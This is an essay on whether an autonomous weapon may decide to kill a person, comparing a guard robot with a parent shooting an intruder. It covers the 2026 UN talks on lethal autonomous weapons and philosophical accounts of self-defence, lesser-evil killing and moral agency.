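# Whether a machine may decide to kill a person, compared with human killing in defence of family or to prevent a greater evil

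## What it means for a machine to decide to kill

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used such weapons against missiles and aircraft for decades, and better sensors and software are widening the range of targets they can find. Philosophers, lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether it is wrong to let an autonomous weapon kill a person. Their disagreement is hard to settle, partly because nearly everyone accepts that people may sometimes kill each other.

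In one case, a parent shoots an armed intruder who is about to kill a child. Most people accept this if nothing milder would have stopped him. In a second case, the parent is asleep upstairs, and a guard robot that the parent installed some months earlier shoots the intruder. The threat is the same and the child survives both times. If the robot's killing is worse, the parent must have something morally important that the robot lacks.

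### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

The definition above follows a United States Department of Defense directive. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that most legal scholars and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, rely on the same two capacities, selecting a target and engaging it. A weapon can have both without artificial intelligence. The Turkish broadcaster Anews explains that the person or body that activates the weapon, the deployer, may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where.

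A remotely controlled drone is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot picks the target and fires. Like a rifle, the drone puts distance between killer and victim, but a person still chooses the victim. Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon either. Sari distinguishes such decision-support systems from autonomous weapons because they inform a decision to use violence but do not apply force themselves. This distinction is clear in law but can be slight in practice, since an officer who approves every recommendation after a glance adds little to what the software has done.

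Landmines are harder to classify. A mine kills without further human intervention, and whoever laid it does not know who will tread on it. The best reason not to say that a mine decides to kill is that it does not select its victims. Sari observes that to select ordinarily means to choose among alternatives by some set of criteria, and a mine goes off under whatever presses hard enough. A pressure threshold is arguably a criterion too, though a very crude one, so it seems better to put the mine at the bottom of a scale than to insist on a sharp line. Unlike the mine, the guard robot can pick out one person in a room and spare another.

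The existing weapon most like the robot is the sentry gun, which fires on anything that moves within a set area. Military writers often classify weapons by the human's place in a "loop". A person in the loop must act before the weapon fires, and a person on the loop can step in to stop it. A weapon that is out of the loop selects and engages targets on its own once activated. Sentry guns are hard to classify because a commander can always turn them off. *Warfare* (2026), a reference-book entry, still places them out of the loop, on the ground that a human's ability to monitor and react falls far short of the machine's. A parent who can override the robot by phone is in the same position as the commander if the parent is asleep when the window breaks.

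### Three senses of "decide"

Critics often warn of machines that decide who lives and who dies. "Decide" can have at least three meanings here, and people argue badly when they switch from one to another.

A device decides in the *triggering* sense when its output sets off force. A mine's fuse does this, and so does the guard robot when its software sends the signal to fire. Nobody disputes that existing weapons decide in this sense.

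A device decides in the *selecting* sense when it takes one of several options under a rule. The guard robot sees a child, a babysitter and a stranger with a raised pistol, compares each with its stored description of an armed intruder, and fires on the stranger. *Warfare* describes a similar process in Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system, which finds an object by radar and then uses information such as its direction and speed to determine whether it is a viable target. So existing weapons select too, but lawyers dispute how much of the selecting the machine does. Sari describes target selection as a long process in which a pool of candidates shrinks step by step. He expects autonomous weapons to perform only some late steps, such as matching sensor data against a profile that people wrote beforehand. On his account, people do part of the selecting even when the weapon is genuinely autonomous.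 In the house, the parent chose armed intruders as the type of target, and the robot picked out the stranger because he fit that description.

To decide in the *judging* sense is to weigh the reasons for and against killing someone and conclude that he ought to die, or at least that one may kill him. *Warfare* denies that any machine yet has anything like moral agency and treats today's weapons as tools that operators wield. But its description of moral agency is loose. One example it gives is debating the merits of an action with logical reasoning, and a language model can already produce such a debate on request. Whether the model thereby judges anything, or could answer for its conclusion, is contested. The weapons that Sari describes match profiles and do not weigh reasons at all.

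If the machines in question do not judge that a person ought to die, the objection that no machine should make that judgement does not apply to them. A better objection is that a person has died although nobody, at the time, judged that he should. But a parent who fires in terror half a second after opening a door may not have weighed anything either, so the objector has to explain why the parent's capacity to judge counts even when the parent had no time to use it.

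### Holding the facts fixed

Comparing the parent with the robot helps us understand machines only if everything else stays the same. Both must face the same man with the same gun at the same moment, be right about him, and have no gentler way to stop him. If the parent shoots a would-be murderer and the robot shoots a teenager who climbed in to fetch a ball, the robot's killing is plainly worse, but this shows only that it is bad to kill the wrong person. A parent who shot the teenager would also have done a terrible thing. Defenders of machines can bias the comparison the other way by choosing a robot that never errs and a drunk parent who fires through a closed door.

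The parent decides while looking at the intruder, whereas the robot acts on instructions the parent gave months before the intruder arrived. The comparison can't remove this difference, because acting later without further human intervention is what makes the robot autonomous. A case against machines as such has to rest on differences of this kind rather than on eyesight, reaction time or error rate, which vary from one model to the next and from one parent to the next.

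The same reasoning separates public objections to machine killing in itself, which would stand even if the machine never made a mistake, from objections to poor performance, which would fall away once the machine worked well. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, a report from the American broadcaster NPR, has an example of each. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned that allowing fully autonomous weapons to kill would be "crossing a moral red line". Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worried that such weapons will fail to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender, and she tied the worry to "the technology we are seeing". Greater accuracy would not answer Guterres's objection, but better technology could in principle answer Haines's. How well machines and soldiers actually tell such people apart is a matter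 for evidence.

Campaigners tend to present both sorts of objection together. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) listed unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias among the risks, and ended with a warning about human dignity. Engineers might reduce these risks, but if dying on a machine's decision is an affront to dignity, they cannot change that. Accountability, also on the list, is hard to classify. A weapon that never killed wrongly would leave no wrongful death to answer for, but a single mistake would raise the question of who is responsible, and it would be rash to expect a weapon that makes none.

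Some fears fit neither description. The NPR report describes a hypothetical swarm of drones ordered to kill everyone wearing a red sweater. The swarm would be working as intended, and the people who gave the order would be to blame. They would commit the same wrong by sending gunmen, although drones may be cheaper and a gunman might refuse.

### Weapons in use and the talks in Geneva

The best-documented autonomous weapons do not search for people. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, searches for incoming threats, evaluates them and fires without operator input during the engagement. More than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari reports that states have so far used systems of this type mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. An aircraft may have a crew, so even these weapons can kill a person whom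 no human selected.

The record on newer weapons is less clear. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. NPR reported in November 2026 that the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza were still under remote human control. The reports may both be right, since they do not describe the same set of weapons. Anews points out that public information does not always establish how far a human was involved in a given attack. This evidence is not enough to say with certainty whether machines already choose and kill people in Ukraine and Gaza.

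States have discussed the matter for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the report at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts agreed on a working definition, the application of the laws of war with related prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and responsibility. They left open whether any of this should become binding law. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their draft from the previous December, said that responsibility "cannot be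 transferred to machines". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, so the draft is only a rough guide to what states accepted.

The definition of an autonomous weapon remained in dispute until the final hours of the UN talks. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it selects which members to attack, unless the people behind the attack have themselves determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The laws of war do not apply to a private house, but the distinction carries over. A guard robot instructed to fire on armed strangers would count as autonomous, but arguably not if it were sent after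 one man whom the parent had picked out.

The UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that several states disliked the exception. Ireland called it a loophole, arguing that the longer a weapon operates and the farther it ranges, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. Bangladesh wanted a human to determine each target within a group. Both points are relevant to a robot that has stood in a hallway for months.

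The convention's Review Conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries favoured legally binding rules on a short timetable. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention's consensus rule allows a single country to block a decision. The states agreed instead on a new mandate for the experts, who will continue developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take.

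Russia's delegate had argued at the September meeting that existing law applies in full, that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons offer large advantages in limiting harm. The last point is an argument about how well the weapons perform, this time in their favour. The United States had proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. Britain and China welcomed the experts' report in September and supported further work under the convention but did not call for a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed treaty negotiations. The Pope had also called for binding rules.

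The ICRC would go further than most drafts by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature (ICRC 2026). Under such a rule, a Phalanx could still shoot at missiles, but a military version of the guard robot would be unlawful however accurately it fired.

The UN General Assembly in New York can decide by majority, and its votes have gone differently from the talks in Geneva. In resolution 80/57, the Assembly urged the convention's members to complete the experts' elements with a view to future negotiations. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. After the conference the ICRC spoke of a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews'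 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. Governments tired of the consensus rule did this for landmines and concluded the Ottawa Convention, which the United States never ratified.

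## When a person may kill: defence of self, defence of family, and the lesser evil

Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts that the parent may shoot the armed intruder, but philosophers disagree about why. One explanation is that the intruder has lost his strong right not to be killed. He is then liable to be killed, and a necessary and proportionate killing does not wrong him. The other is that he still has the right, but the parent has a strong enough reason to override it. In that case the parent may need a lesser-evil justification, which would require the killing to prevent a much greater harm to others, and the intruder's family could fairly ask for compensation.

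The intruder looks like a clear case of liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) points out that killing one murderous attacker to save one victim saves no extra lives, so the greater good cannot explain why it is permitted. The attacker also has no standing to complain, claim compensation or fight back, which is hard to explain unless he has lost his right not to be killed.

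A justified killing is permissible, while an excused killing is still wrong but the killer bears less blame, or none. In *Self-Defense*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) insists that killing a murderous attacker is justified and not just excusable, because the defender has done nothing wrong. The teenager who climbed in to fetch a ball threatened nobody, so a parent who shoots him acts wrongly, though terror and a dark hallway may partly or entirely excuse the parent. A neighbour who watched calmly through the window and fired the same shot would have done the same wrong and had no such excuse.

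### How an attacker loses the right not to be killed

Thomson argues from a case in which a man who hates you drives a truck at you across a meadow, turning whenever you turn. You have an anti-tank gun. You have a right that he not kill you, and he will violate it unless you kill him. Thomson concludes that the driver no longer has a right that you not kill him, so you may fire. The threat to your life is not enough to justify firing, because once you take aim you threaten the driver's life too, and he plainly may not shoot you in self-defence. He lost his right against you by driving at you. The intruder is in the same position as the driver when the parent raises a gun.

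In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, Jeff McMahan (2005) instead bases liability on what the attacker has done as a responsible agent. On his account, people become liable when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm and have no objective justification for posing it. Harm is unjust if the victim is not liable to it and has not consented to it. McMahan also separates liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when killing him isn't necessary to protect anyone. The intruder's liability gives no such reason, so if he drops the gun and surrenders, the parent may not shoot.

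Even an attacker who is liable to be killed may be killed only if it is necessary. Thomson holds that if the driver would stop when you shouted and waved the gun, you must do that rather than kill him. But a defender has to consider only the options actually available. A parent who never learned karate cannot stun the intruder with a karate blow, and a hidden trapdoor does not count if the parent has no evidence of it. Necessity therefore seems to depend partly on what the defender has reason to believe.

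Whether killing is necessary also depends on the odds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving the victim, while breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance. Killing seems necessary in that case. If breaking his arm had a 70 per cent chance, perhaps killing would no longer be necessary, and the victim would have to accept some extra risk for the attacker's sake.

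A defender's earlier choices may also affect whether killing is justified. Someone who destroys a Taser during an attack and then shoots the attacker dead can hardly claim that nothing milder was available. The same seems true of someone who expected the attack and deliberately left the Taser at home, although this becomes less plausible the more burdensome it is to keep milder means to hand. The philosopher Jonas Haeg disagrees in part. He thinks such choices do not count against a defender whose attacker is culpable, but make killing a blameless attacker harder to justify, without ruling it out.

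Philosophers also dispute whether a needless killing wrongs the attacker. McMahan builds necessity into liability, so the intruder is not liable to be killed if the parent could have avoided killing him. This view has an odd implication. If a gunman chases someone to a cliff edge and the victim, who has a parachute, shoots him instead of jumping, the gunman was not liable to be killed, so he seems to have had a right to defend himself against his own victim. Others hold that attackers are liable because of what they have done, whatever options the defender has. They avoid this implication, but they have to say that a needless killing, though wrong, does not wrong the person killed. That is hard to accept when he attacked only because of a reasonable mistake.

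Proportionality limits the harm a defender may do, even when nothing milder would work. For example, a person may not use a flamethrower on a woman to avoid being slapped by her. Thomson thinks a defender may kill to save their own life, eyes or legs, whether or not the attacker is at fault, but may never kill to save a wallet or a hat. She leaves open whether fault makes a difference in the intermediate case, where the defender would lose only a foot.

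The limit is much stricter for harm to people who are not liable. If a gang sets out to murder one child, it seems a parent may kill every member. But if the only defence is a grenade that will also kill a sleeping neighbour, the good at stake would have to be considerably greater than one life. Many people resist the idea that a defender may kill any number of attackers, especially when the attackers are only partly to blame. It is difficult, though, to explain how killings that are each proportionate could together be excessive.

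### The attacker who is not to blame

Thomson and McMahan agree about murderers but disagree about attackers who have done nothing wrong. Thomson changes the truck case so that a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The driver will still kill you unless you blow up the truck. Thomson holds that you may, and that you are again justified, not just excused. She argues that the drugged driver has no more right to kill you than the murderous one had. If he runs you down, he will have a complete excuse but no justification, so he will have violated your right not to be killed. He therefore has no right that you not kill him to stop him.

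She extends the argument to a fat man whom a villain pushes off a cliff above your deck. If he lands on you, he will survive and you will die. You can save yourself only by shifting an awning so that he falls onto the road below. The man is not acting at all, but Thomson thinks he too would violate your right, and that you may shift the awning.

McMahan replies that a falling boulder can harm you but cannot violate your rights, because it is not subject to moral constraints. Morality constrains people only in what they do as responsible agents, so the falling man, like the boulder, does not violate your rights. On McMahan's account, the falling man is not liable, and neither, it seems, is the drugged driver.

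Thomson has a partial answer. Only moral agents have duties, but they can fail in a duty without choosing to, as when someone promises to meet a friend for lunch and forgets. She can therefore say that the falling man violates a right although a boulder could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a harder problem. A person who maliciously blocks your only way out of a fire plausibly violates your rights. If a violation requires neither fault nor agency, a person who blocks your way out innocently also violates your rights, but Thomson rejects killing innocent people who are merely in the way.

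McMahan's account has its own awkward cases. Suppose a careful motorist loses control of a well-kept car through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. McMahan counts the motorist as liable to be killed, because he chose to drive knowing that driving carries a tiny risk to others. A man who makes a phone call is not liable, even if a villain has secretly wired the phone to a bomb, because phoning is not a risky kind of activity. So a person's life can depend on the difference between a very small risk and an even smaller one. The pedestrian also chose to go out, knowing that cars sometimes crash. McMahan concedes that the motorist and pedestrian differ only slightly, but thinks that if one of them must bear the whole harm, it should be the one who imposed the risk.

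The hardest case for the responsibility account involves a parent. A notorious child-killer has escaped from prison, and his innocent twin, whose car has broken down nearby, rings a family's doorbell. The parent mistakes him for the murderer and aims a gun at him. On the responsibility account, the parent is liable to be killed, so the twin may shoot first. Defenders of the account often say that people who take moral gambles should bear the losses. But people can usually decline a gamble, and this parent did what all the evidence suggested a parent must do.

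McMahan admits that most of us have weak or doubtful intuitions about the motorist, so neither side can treat such cases as proof. Some of the disagreement would disappear if defender and attacker could share the harm. McMahan thinks the pedestrian might have to accept a minor injury if this would spare the motorist's life. The philosopher Shannon Brandt Ford argues that a defender must share the harm or risk equally with a blameless threat if both can survive.

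If the intruder is sane and means to murder the child, Thomson and McMahan both think the parent may shoot him. If someone has drugged the intruder, Thomson would still allow the parent to shoot, but McMahan would not consider the intruder liable to be killed. Anyone who agrees with McMahan and still thinks the parent may shoot needs a justification other than liability. The most obvious candidate is the bond between parent and child.

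### What kinship adds

When the attacker is liable, a stranger who sees him through the window may shoot him too. The justification is agent-neutral, meaning that anyone in a position to act may use it. Thomson rests the permission on the "entirely impersonal fact" that the attacker will otherwise violate a right. She rejects the idea that only the victim, or someone who loves the victim, may act on it, since that could leave an unloved person with no defender. Her main qualification is respect for the autonomy of people who would rather defend themselves, but this hardly applies when a life is at stake, let alone a child's.

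Kinship has more to do with whether a person must act than with whether they may. Thomson thinks that a stranger may choose to do nothing. Others believe that strangers must help if they can do so without excessive sacrifice, and hardly anyone would say that a parent with a loaded gun may stand by. The Catechism of the Catholic Church teaches that for someone responsible for the lives of others, legitimate defence can be a grave duty as well as a right. It applies the same reasoning to public authorities. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* recounts that a nation may defend itself by force only against lasting, grave and certain damage, after other means have failed, with serious prospects of success and without causing greater evils. However, it also reports that Pope Leo XIV now calls just war theory outdated and accepts only self-defence "in the strictest sense".

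Seth Lazar's *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* (2013) gives the fullest argument that close relationships also affect whom one may harm. An associative duty is one that a person owes to someone because of a valuable relationship, such as friendship or parenthood. Lazar claims that such duties require people to make greater sacrifices than they would have to make for strangers, which few would deny. For example, a parent must run risks for a child that a passer-by may decline. He also claims that associative duties weigh more heavily against other moral considerations, including other people's rights not to be killed. Most philosophers have rejected this second claim, holding that love for one person cannot override a serious duty not to harm another.

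If Lazar is right, the parent may be justified in killing the drugged intruder even if the intruder is not liable to be killed and a stranger may not kill him. Other philosophers reach a similar result through a permission that only particular people have, called an agent-relative permission. Jonathan Quong, for example, argues that people may give extra weight to their own lives and to the lives of those close to them. Both views have the strange consequence that the intruder may defend himself against the parent, because he still has his right not to be killed. If the intruder's mother were in the house, she would presumably have the same permission as the parent, and could shoot the parent to save her son.

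An agent-relative permission also needs a limit. Thomson imagines a starving prisoner whose captors put a plump baby in the cell, and nobody thinks he may eat it. The more realistic worry is that a permission for parents to kill a blameless attacker would also let them kill a bystander. Lazar accepts this for some cases. He reasons that you may divert a meteor from five strangers even if it will then kill one bystander, and that you may save your own child instead of five strangers. Saving the child therefore outweighs saving the five, which outweighs the duty not to kill the bystander, so saving the child outweighs that duty too. On this argument, a parent may divert the meteor from the child onto the bystander.

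McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, doubts that one can chain such judgements together, because whether an act is permissible can depend on the alternatives. Even if the argument works, he says, it covers only cases where someone redirects an existing threat. If the parent could save the child only by setting off an explosion that would kill a bystander, McMahan thinks most people would forbid it. He allows that a parent might have more latitude than the child would have in its own defence, since the bond with a child may be a stronger reason than self-preservation. Lazar's *A Reply to McMahan* claims only that duties to loved ones can justify some of the less wrongful ways of killing people who are not liable to be killed, and these do not include using a neighbour as a human shield.

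McMahan has the stronger argument. The meteor argument gives a parent some latitude in a very unusual emergency, but no general licence to put other people's children at risk for the sake of their own. Most of the bystanders a frightened parent might endanger would face a new threat, such as a stray bullet.

### Killing one to save five

A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one workman. The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the original version of this case in 1967, along with the case of a pilot who steers a crashing plane towards a less crowded district. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley. The workman threatens nobody and has lost no rights, so the justification must be that his death is the lesser evil. This justification is agent-neutral, meaning that anyone at the switch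 may use it.

The workman's right explains why saving two people might not be enough to justify turning the trolley onto him. His right counts in addition to his life, so the engineer may override it only if turning the trolley prevents much more harm than it does. If only the number of deaths mattered, it would be right to turn the trolley to save two people, just as it is to save five. Nobody has established how large the difference in harm must be. Philosophers use five by convention, and when one of them assumes that five would be enough and four would not, it is only for the sake of an example.

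Thomson thinks any solution must explain why the numbers matter, and she tentatively suggests one. All six people would have had a better chance of surviving if they had decided in advance on a policy of turning the trolley. If each was equally likely to end up alone on the side track, the policy reduces each person's risk of death from five in six to one in six. But with two people on the main track and one on the side, it reduces the risk from two in three to one in three, so the argument seems to favour turning the trolley there too and doesn't explain why many people hesitate to do so.

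Thomson and others have also argued that the engineer may refuse, since no one can be morally required to kill the workman. Helen Frowe disagrees. We normally have a duty to rescue people when we can do so with little sacrifice and without disproportionate harm to others. If killing the workman is the lesser evil, she argues, the engineer meets these conditions and must turn the trolley.

Perhaps the workman may defend himself. McMahan discusses a bomber pilot in a just war who is about to destroy a military target and will unavoidably kill some civilians in a neutral country. The pilot is not liable to attack, because his action is justified, but he will still wrong the civilians. McMahan thinks that they may shoot him down in self-defence, that the pilot may attack them first to protect himself, and that outsiders must not intervene. Frowe rejects this reasoning in the trolley case, arguing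 that if the engineer is morally required to save the five, the workman can't also be permitted to stop her.

### Why pushing a man seems different

Suppose the engineer has no switch but can stop the trolley by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. One person would die and five would live, as before, but most people think pushing him is wrong. One explanation is that turning the trolley redirects a threat that would have killed someone anyway, whereas pushing creates a new threat to a man who was safe. Foot described a similar case, in which doctors could save five patients only by releasing a gas that would kill a sixth, and releasing it also seems wrong.

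Another explanation is that the engineer would be using the man. Thomson's test is whether the plan would still work if the victim vanished. Without the workman, the engineer could still turn the trolley and save the five, but without the heavy man, nothing would stop it. Thomson doubts, however, that using someone is always worse than killing him in other ways. To save himself from an approaching train, a subway worker might drag a colleague out of the only alcove, crush him inside it, or shove him onto the line to stop the train. Only the last would use him, and it seems no worse than the others. But all three wrongly exchange one innocent life for another, so using a person could still make a difference when five lives are at stake.

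The oldest explanation appeals to intention. In his discussion of self-defence in the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life and does not intend the attacker's death. The act becomes unlawful if he uses more force than he needs. Aquinas allowed only people with public authority, acting for the common good, to intend the death itself. The Catechism of the Catholic Church repeats his reasoning.

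Later writers turned this into the doctrine of double effect, a general rule about harming people for a good end. In Thomson's rough version, the good must be in proportion to the harm, and the agent must not intend the harm as a means to it. Under this rule, a pilot may bomb a munitions factory knowing that children in the hospital next door will die, but he may not bomb the hospital to terrify the enemy into surrender. The engineer foresees the workman's death without intending it. Whoever pushes the heavy man needs the trolley to hit him, and defenders of the doctrine have to argue that this is close enough to intending his death.

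Thomson rejects the doctrine. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a factory and a hospital, and she finds it absurd to reply that it depends on what he intends. The target, the bombs and the deaths would be the same whatever his intention. On her view, a bad intention makes the pilot a worse man but does not change whether he may bomb the town. If she is right, something other than the engineer's state of mind must explain the difference between turning and pushing.

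### Hijacked aircraft and the limits of state power

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the Aviation Security Act, which permitted killing as a lesser evil. The Act let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it as a weapon against human lives and nothing else would stop it. If hijackers were flying an airliner into a full stadium, the passengers would almost certainly die within minutes anyway, and shooting the plane down might save thousands of people on the ground.

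The court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006. It held that the state would treat innocent passengers and crew as mere objects if it killed them to save others, and that this violated the right to life together with the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The judges refused to give less weight to the lives of people who had only a short time left, and rejected the suggestion that people accept such a death when they board a plane. They also found that the federal parliament lacked the power to pass the provision.

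The dignity argument did not protect hijackers. The judges reasoned that a state treats attackers as responsible agents when it holds them to the consequences of their own choices, which is close to McMahan's account of liability. They denied the state the lesser-evil justification, but left open how a criminal court should treat a pilot who shot down a full airliner anyway, including whether the pilot might have a justification or an excuse.

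It is debatable whether shooting down the plane would use the passengers as a means. By Thomson's test it would not, since the air force could destroy an empty plane just as effectively. Their deaths look more like a side effect, as the workman's is. On that reading, the court went well beyond a ban on using people as means by ruling out a law that authorises the state to kill innocent people, even when killing them would save far more people and they are about to die anyway.

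Jonathan Parry's *Authority and Harm*, by contrast, proposes that orders can justify some killings. He imagines a volcanic eruption in which a government orders citizens to dig trenches to steer the lava away from crowded areas. The government coordinates the digging and knows more than any one citizen, so people will save more lives by obeying than by deciding for themselves. Parry argues that they must therefore obey even some mistaken orders that kill innocent people without preventing a greater harm, though not clearly mistaken ones, because a citizen who second-guessed each order would lose the benefit of obeying. He expects many readers to find this repugnant, and he softens it by arguing that an order does not make it harder for the victims to justify defending themselves.

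### The pacifist denial

Strict pacifists condemn the parent's shot as well as the air force's. In an 1896 letter, Leo Tolstoy, the Russian novelist and Christian pacifist, discussed a case almost exactly like the parent's, in which a man sees a robber about to kill a child. Tolstoy argued that if the man kills the robber he certainly takes a life, but he cannot be certain that the robber would have killed the child. This is a good reason not to shoot hastily, but it is too strict as a general objection. Hardly anyone facing an attacker could be certain, and the requirement of necessity already takes probabilities into account.

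A pacifist can also hold that nothing a person does removes his right to life. That position is consistent, but it requires the parent to let the child die when shooting the intruder would save the child, even though only the intruder has done wrong. Most people cannot accept this, and no argument in this debate gives them a strong reason to accept it.

Pacifism about war is harder to dismiss. *Soldiers, Self-Defense, and Killing in War*, by Peter Kilner, examines Richard Norman's argument that killing in combat fails the moral requirements of self-defence. Lazar explains that the worry is serious because, if slight responsibility makes enemy soldiers liable to be killed, nearly every adult who votes and pays taxes is liable too. If liability requires more responsibility than that, many of the soldiers an army must kill are not liable. Lazar concludes that even a justified war violates the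 rights of some of the people it kills, and that weightier reasons, including duties to loved ones, must sometimes override those rights. McMahan thinks Lazar overestimates how many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable, but agrees that there are some.

### What each justification requires

The table sets out the justifications as those who accept them understand them. Philosophers disagree most about what the killer must believe. On an objective view, such as McMahan's, whether a killing is justified depends on the facts, and a reasonable mistake only excuses the killer. On other views, a reasonable belief can justify the killing even if it is mistaken.

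| Justification | What must be true | What the killer must believe | Relation to those saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The target is responsible for an unjust threat (McMahan) or will otherwise violate a right (Thomson). Killing is necessary and proportionate. | Disputed. On some views, that the threat is real and nothing milder will work. | None |
| Agent-relative permission | An innocent person threatens the killer or a loved one, or someone can redirect a threat onto a bystander (Lazar). Killing is necessary, and nobody uses the victim as a means. | Disputed. At least that the person in danger is oneself or a loved one, if the killer is to act on the permission. | Must be oneself, one's child or someone similarly close |
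| Lesser evil | The killing prevents a much greater harm, and nothing milder would. On most views, the killer does not use the victim as a means. | Under double effect, the killer must foresee the death and not intend it. Thomson denies that intention matters. | None |
| Orders (Parry) | The authority is legitimate, people do better overall by obeying it, and the order is not clearly mistaken. | That the order comes from the authority. | None, but the killer must be subject to the authority |

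A machine could meet the conditions in the facts column as well as a person could. Whether the intruder is liable, or whether a shout would stop him, does not depend on who or what fires, though a machine may get such things wrong. The belief column is more difficult. The guard robot stores data that match an armed stranger, but it is doubtful that it believes anything about him, or that it could intend to save the child and merely foresee the stranger's death. How much this matters depends on whether a killer must know the facts that justify the killing. The robot would fail the relation column wherever an entry requires the killer to be a loved one of the child. This makes no difference if the intruder is liable. But if someone has drugged the intruder, and only the child's family may kill him, the robot may fire only if it can act on the parent's permission.

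## The view that only a moral agent may take a life

Many people believe that, even when an attacker is liable to be killed, only a moral agent may kill him. A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for its actions. On this view the parent may shoot the intruder but the robot may not, even if both would fire at the same moment and hit the same man.

Some supporters of the view claim that a killer without moral agency kills in a defective way, whether or not the killing wrongs the victim. Others claim that it does wrong the victim. One claim could be true without the other. A hangman who relishes his work may act badly without wronging the condemned man, and a machine that kills an intruder might similarly act in a defective way without wronging him.

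### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons that better engineering would not remove. They contend that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that runs on rules cannot reproduce it. They also contend that a machine acts for no reasons at all, and so lacks the right reasons even when it kills the right people. The argument about reasons runs roughly as follows:

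1. A killing in war is morally defective in one respect if whoever or whatever selects the victim does not act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states. On one theory these are a desire and a belief. On another, the agent must take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. Such states probably require consciousness, which machines lack.
4. So a machine does not act for reasons, and therefore does not act for the right ones.
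5. So when a machine selects and kills someone, the killing is morally defective in one respect, even if a conscientious soldier would have killed the same person.

Premise 1 has a long history. Right intention is one of the traditional conditions for going to war, and Christian writers since Augustine have also expected it of individual soldiers. Purves and colleagues also give the example of a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of a race he hates, but who obeys the laws of war and shoots only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about a commander who sent him into battle when a decent soldier was available. They would probably also be uneasy about a soldier with no moral feelings who kills legitimate targets only because he is ordered to. A machine is more like the soldier with no moral feelings than the racist, because it hates nobody.

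The conclusion is modest, because a killing that is defective in one respect may still be the best option, for instance if the parent would probably miss and the robot would not. The argument also needs a limit. A driverless car that brakes for a child does not act for reasons either, and nobody thinks its braking is worse for that, so premise 1 has to rest on something special about killing.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the argument can also support using machines. A machine that cannot kill for the right reasons cannot kill from hatred or greed either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would favour replacing them with machines. Thomson would reject premise 1 because she thinks a pilot's intentions make no difference to whether he may bomb a town.

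Premise 3 is open to doubt, because some philosophers of mind think that a system can have beliefs and desires without being conscious if its internal states guide its behaviour in the right way. On this view, an advanced system that makes and revises plans might qualify. A weapon that compares camera images with a stored profile almost certainly would not, so the premise can still be relied on in the case of the guard robot.

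The objection about rules is less convincing than it once was, because most of what an advanced system does is now learned from examples rather than written out by engineers as a list of rules. A language model can produce an explanation of why most people would turn the trolley but would not push the heavy man. Those who deny that it judges anything need a reason other than the failure of written rules to capture moral judgment.

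### Moral receptiveness and the freedom not to fire

The philosopher Linda Eggert gives a fuller account of what machines lack, which she calls moral receptiveness. She divides it into three parts. The first is the capacity to perceive the moral features of a situation as moral. The second is the capacity to reason about those features, which includes weighing conflicting values, justifying trade-offs and coping with new kinds of case. The third is a desire to get the decision right and scruples about getting it wrong.

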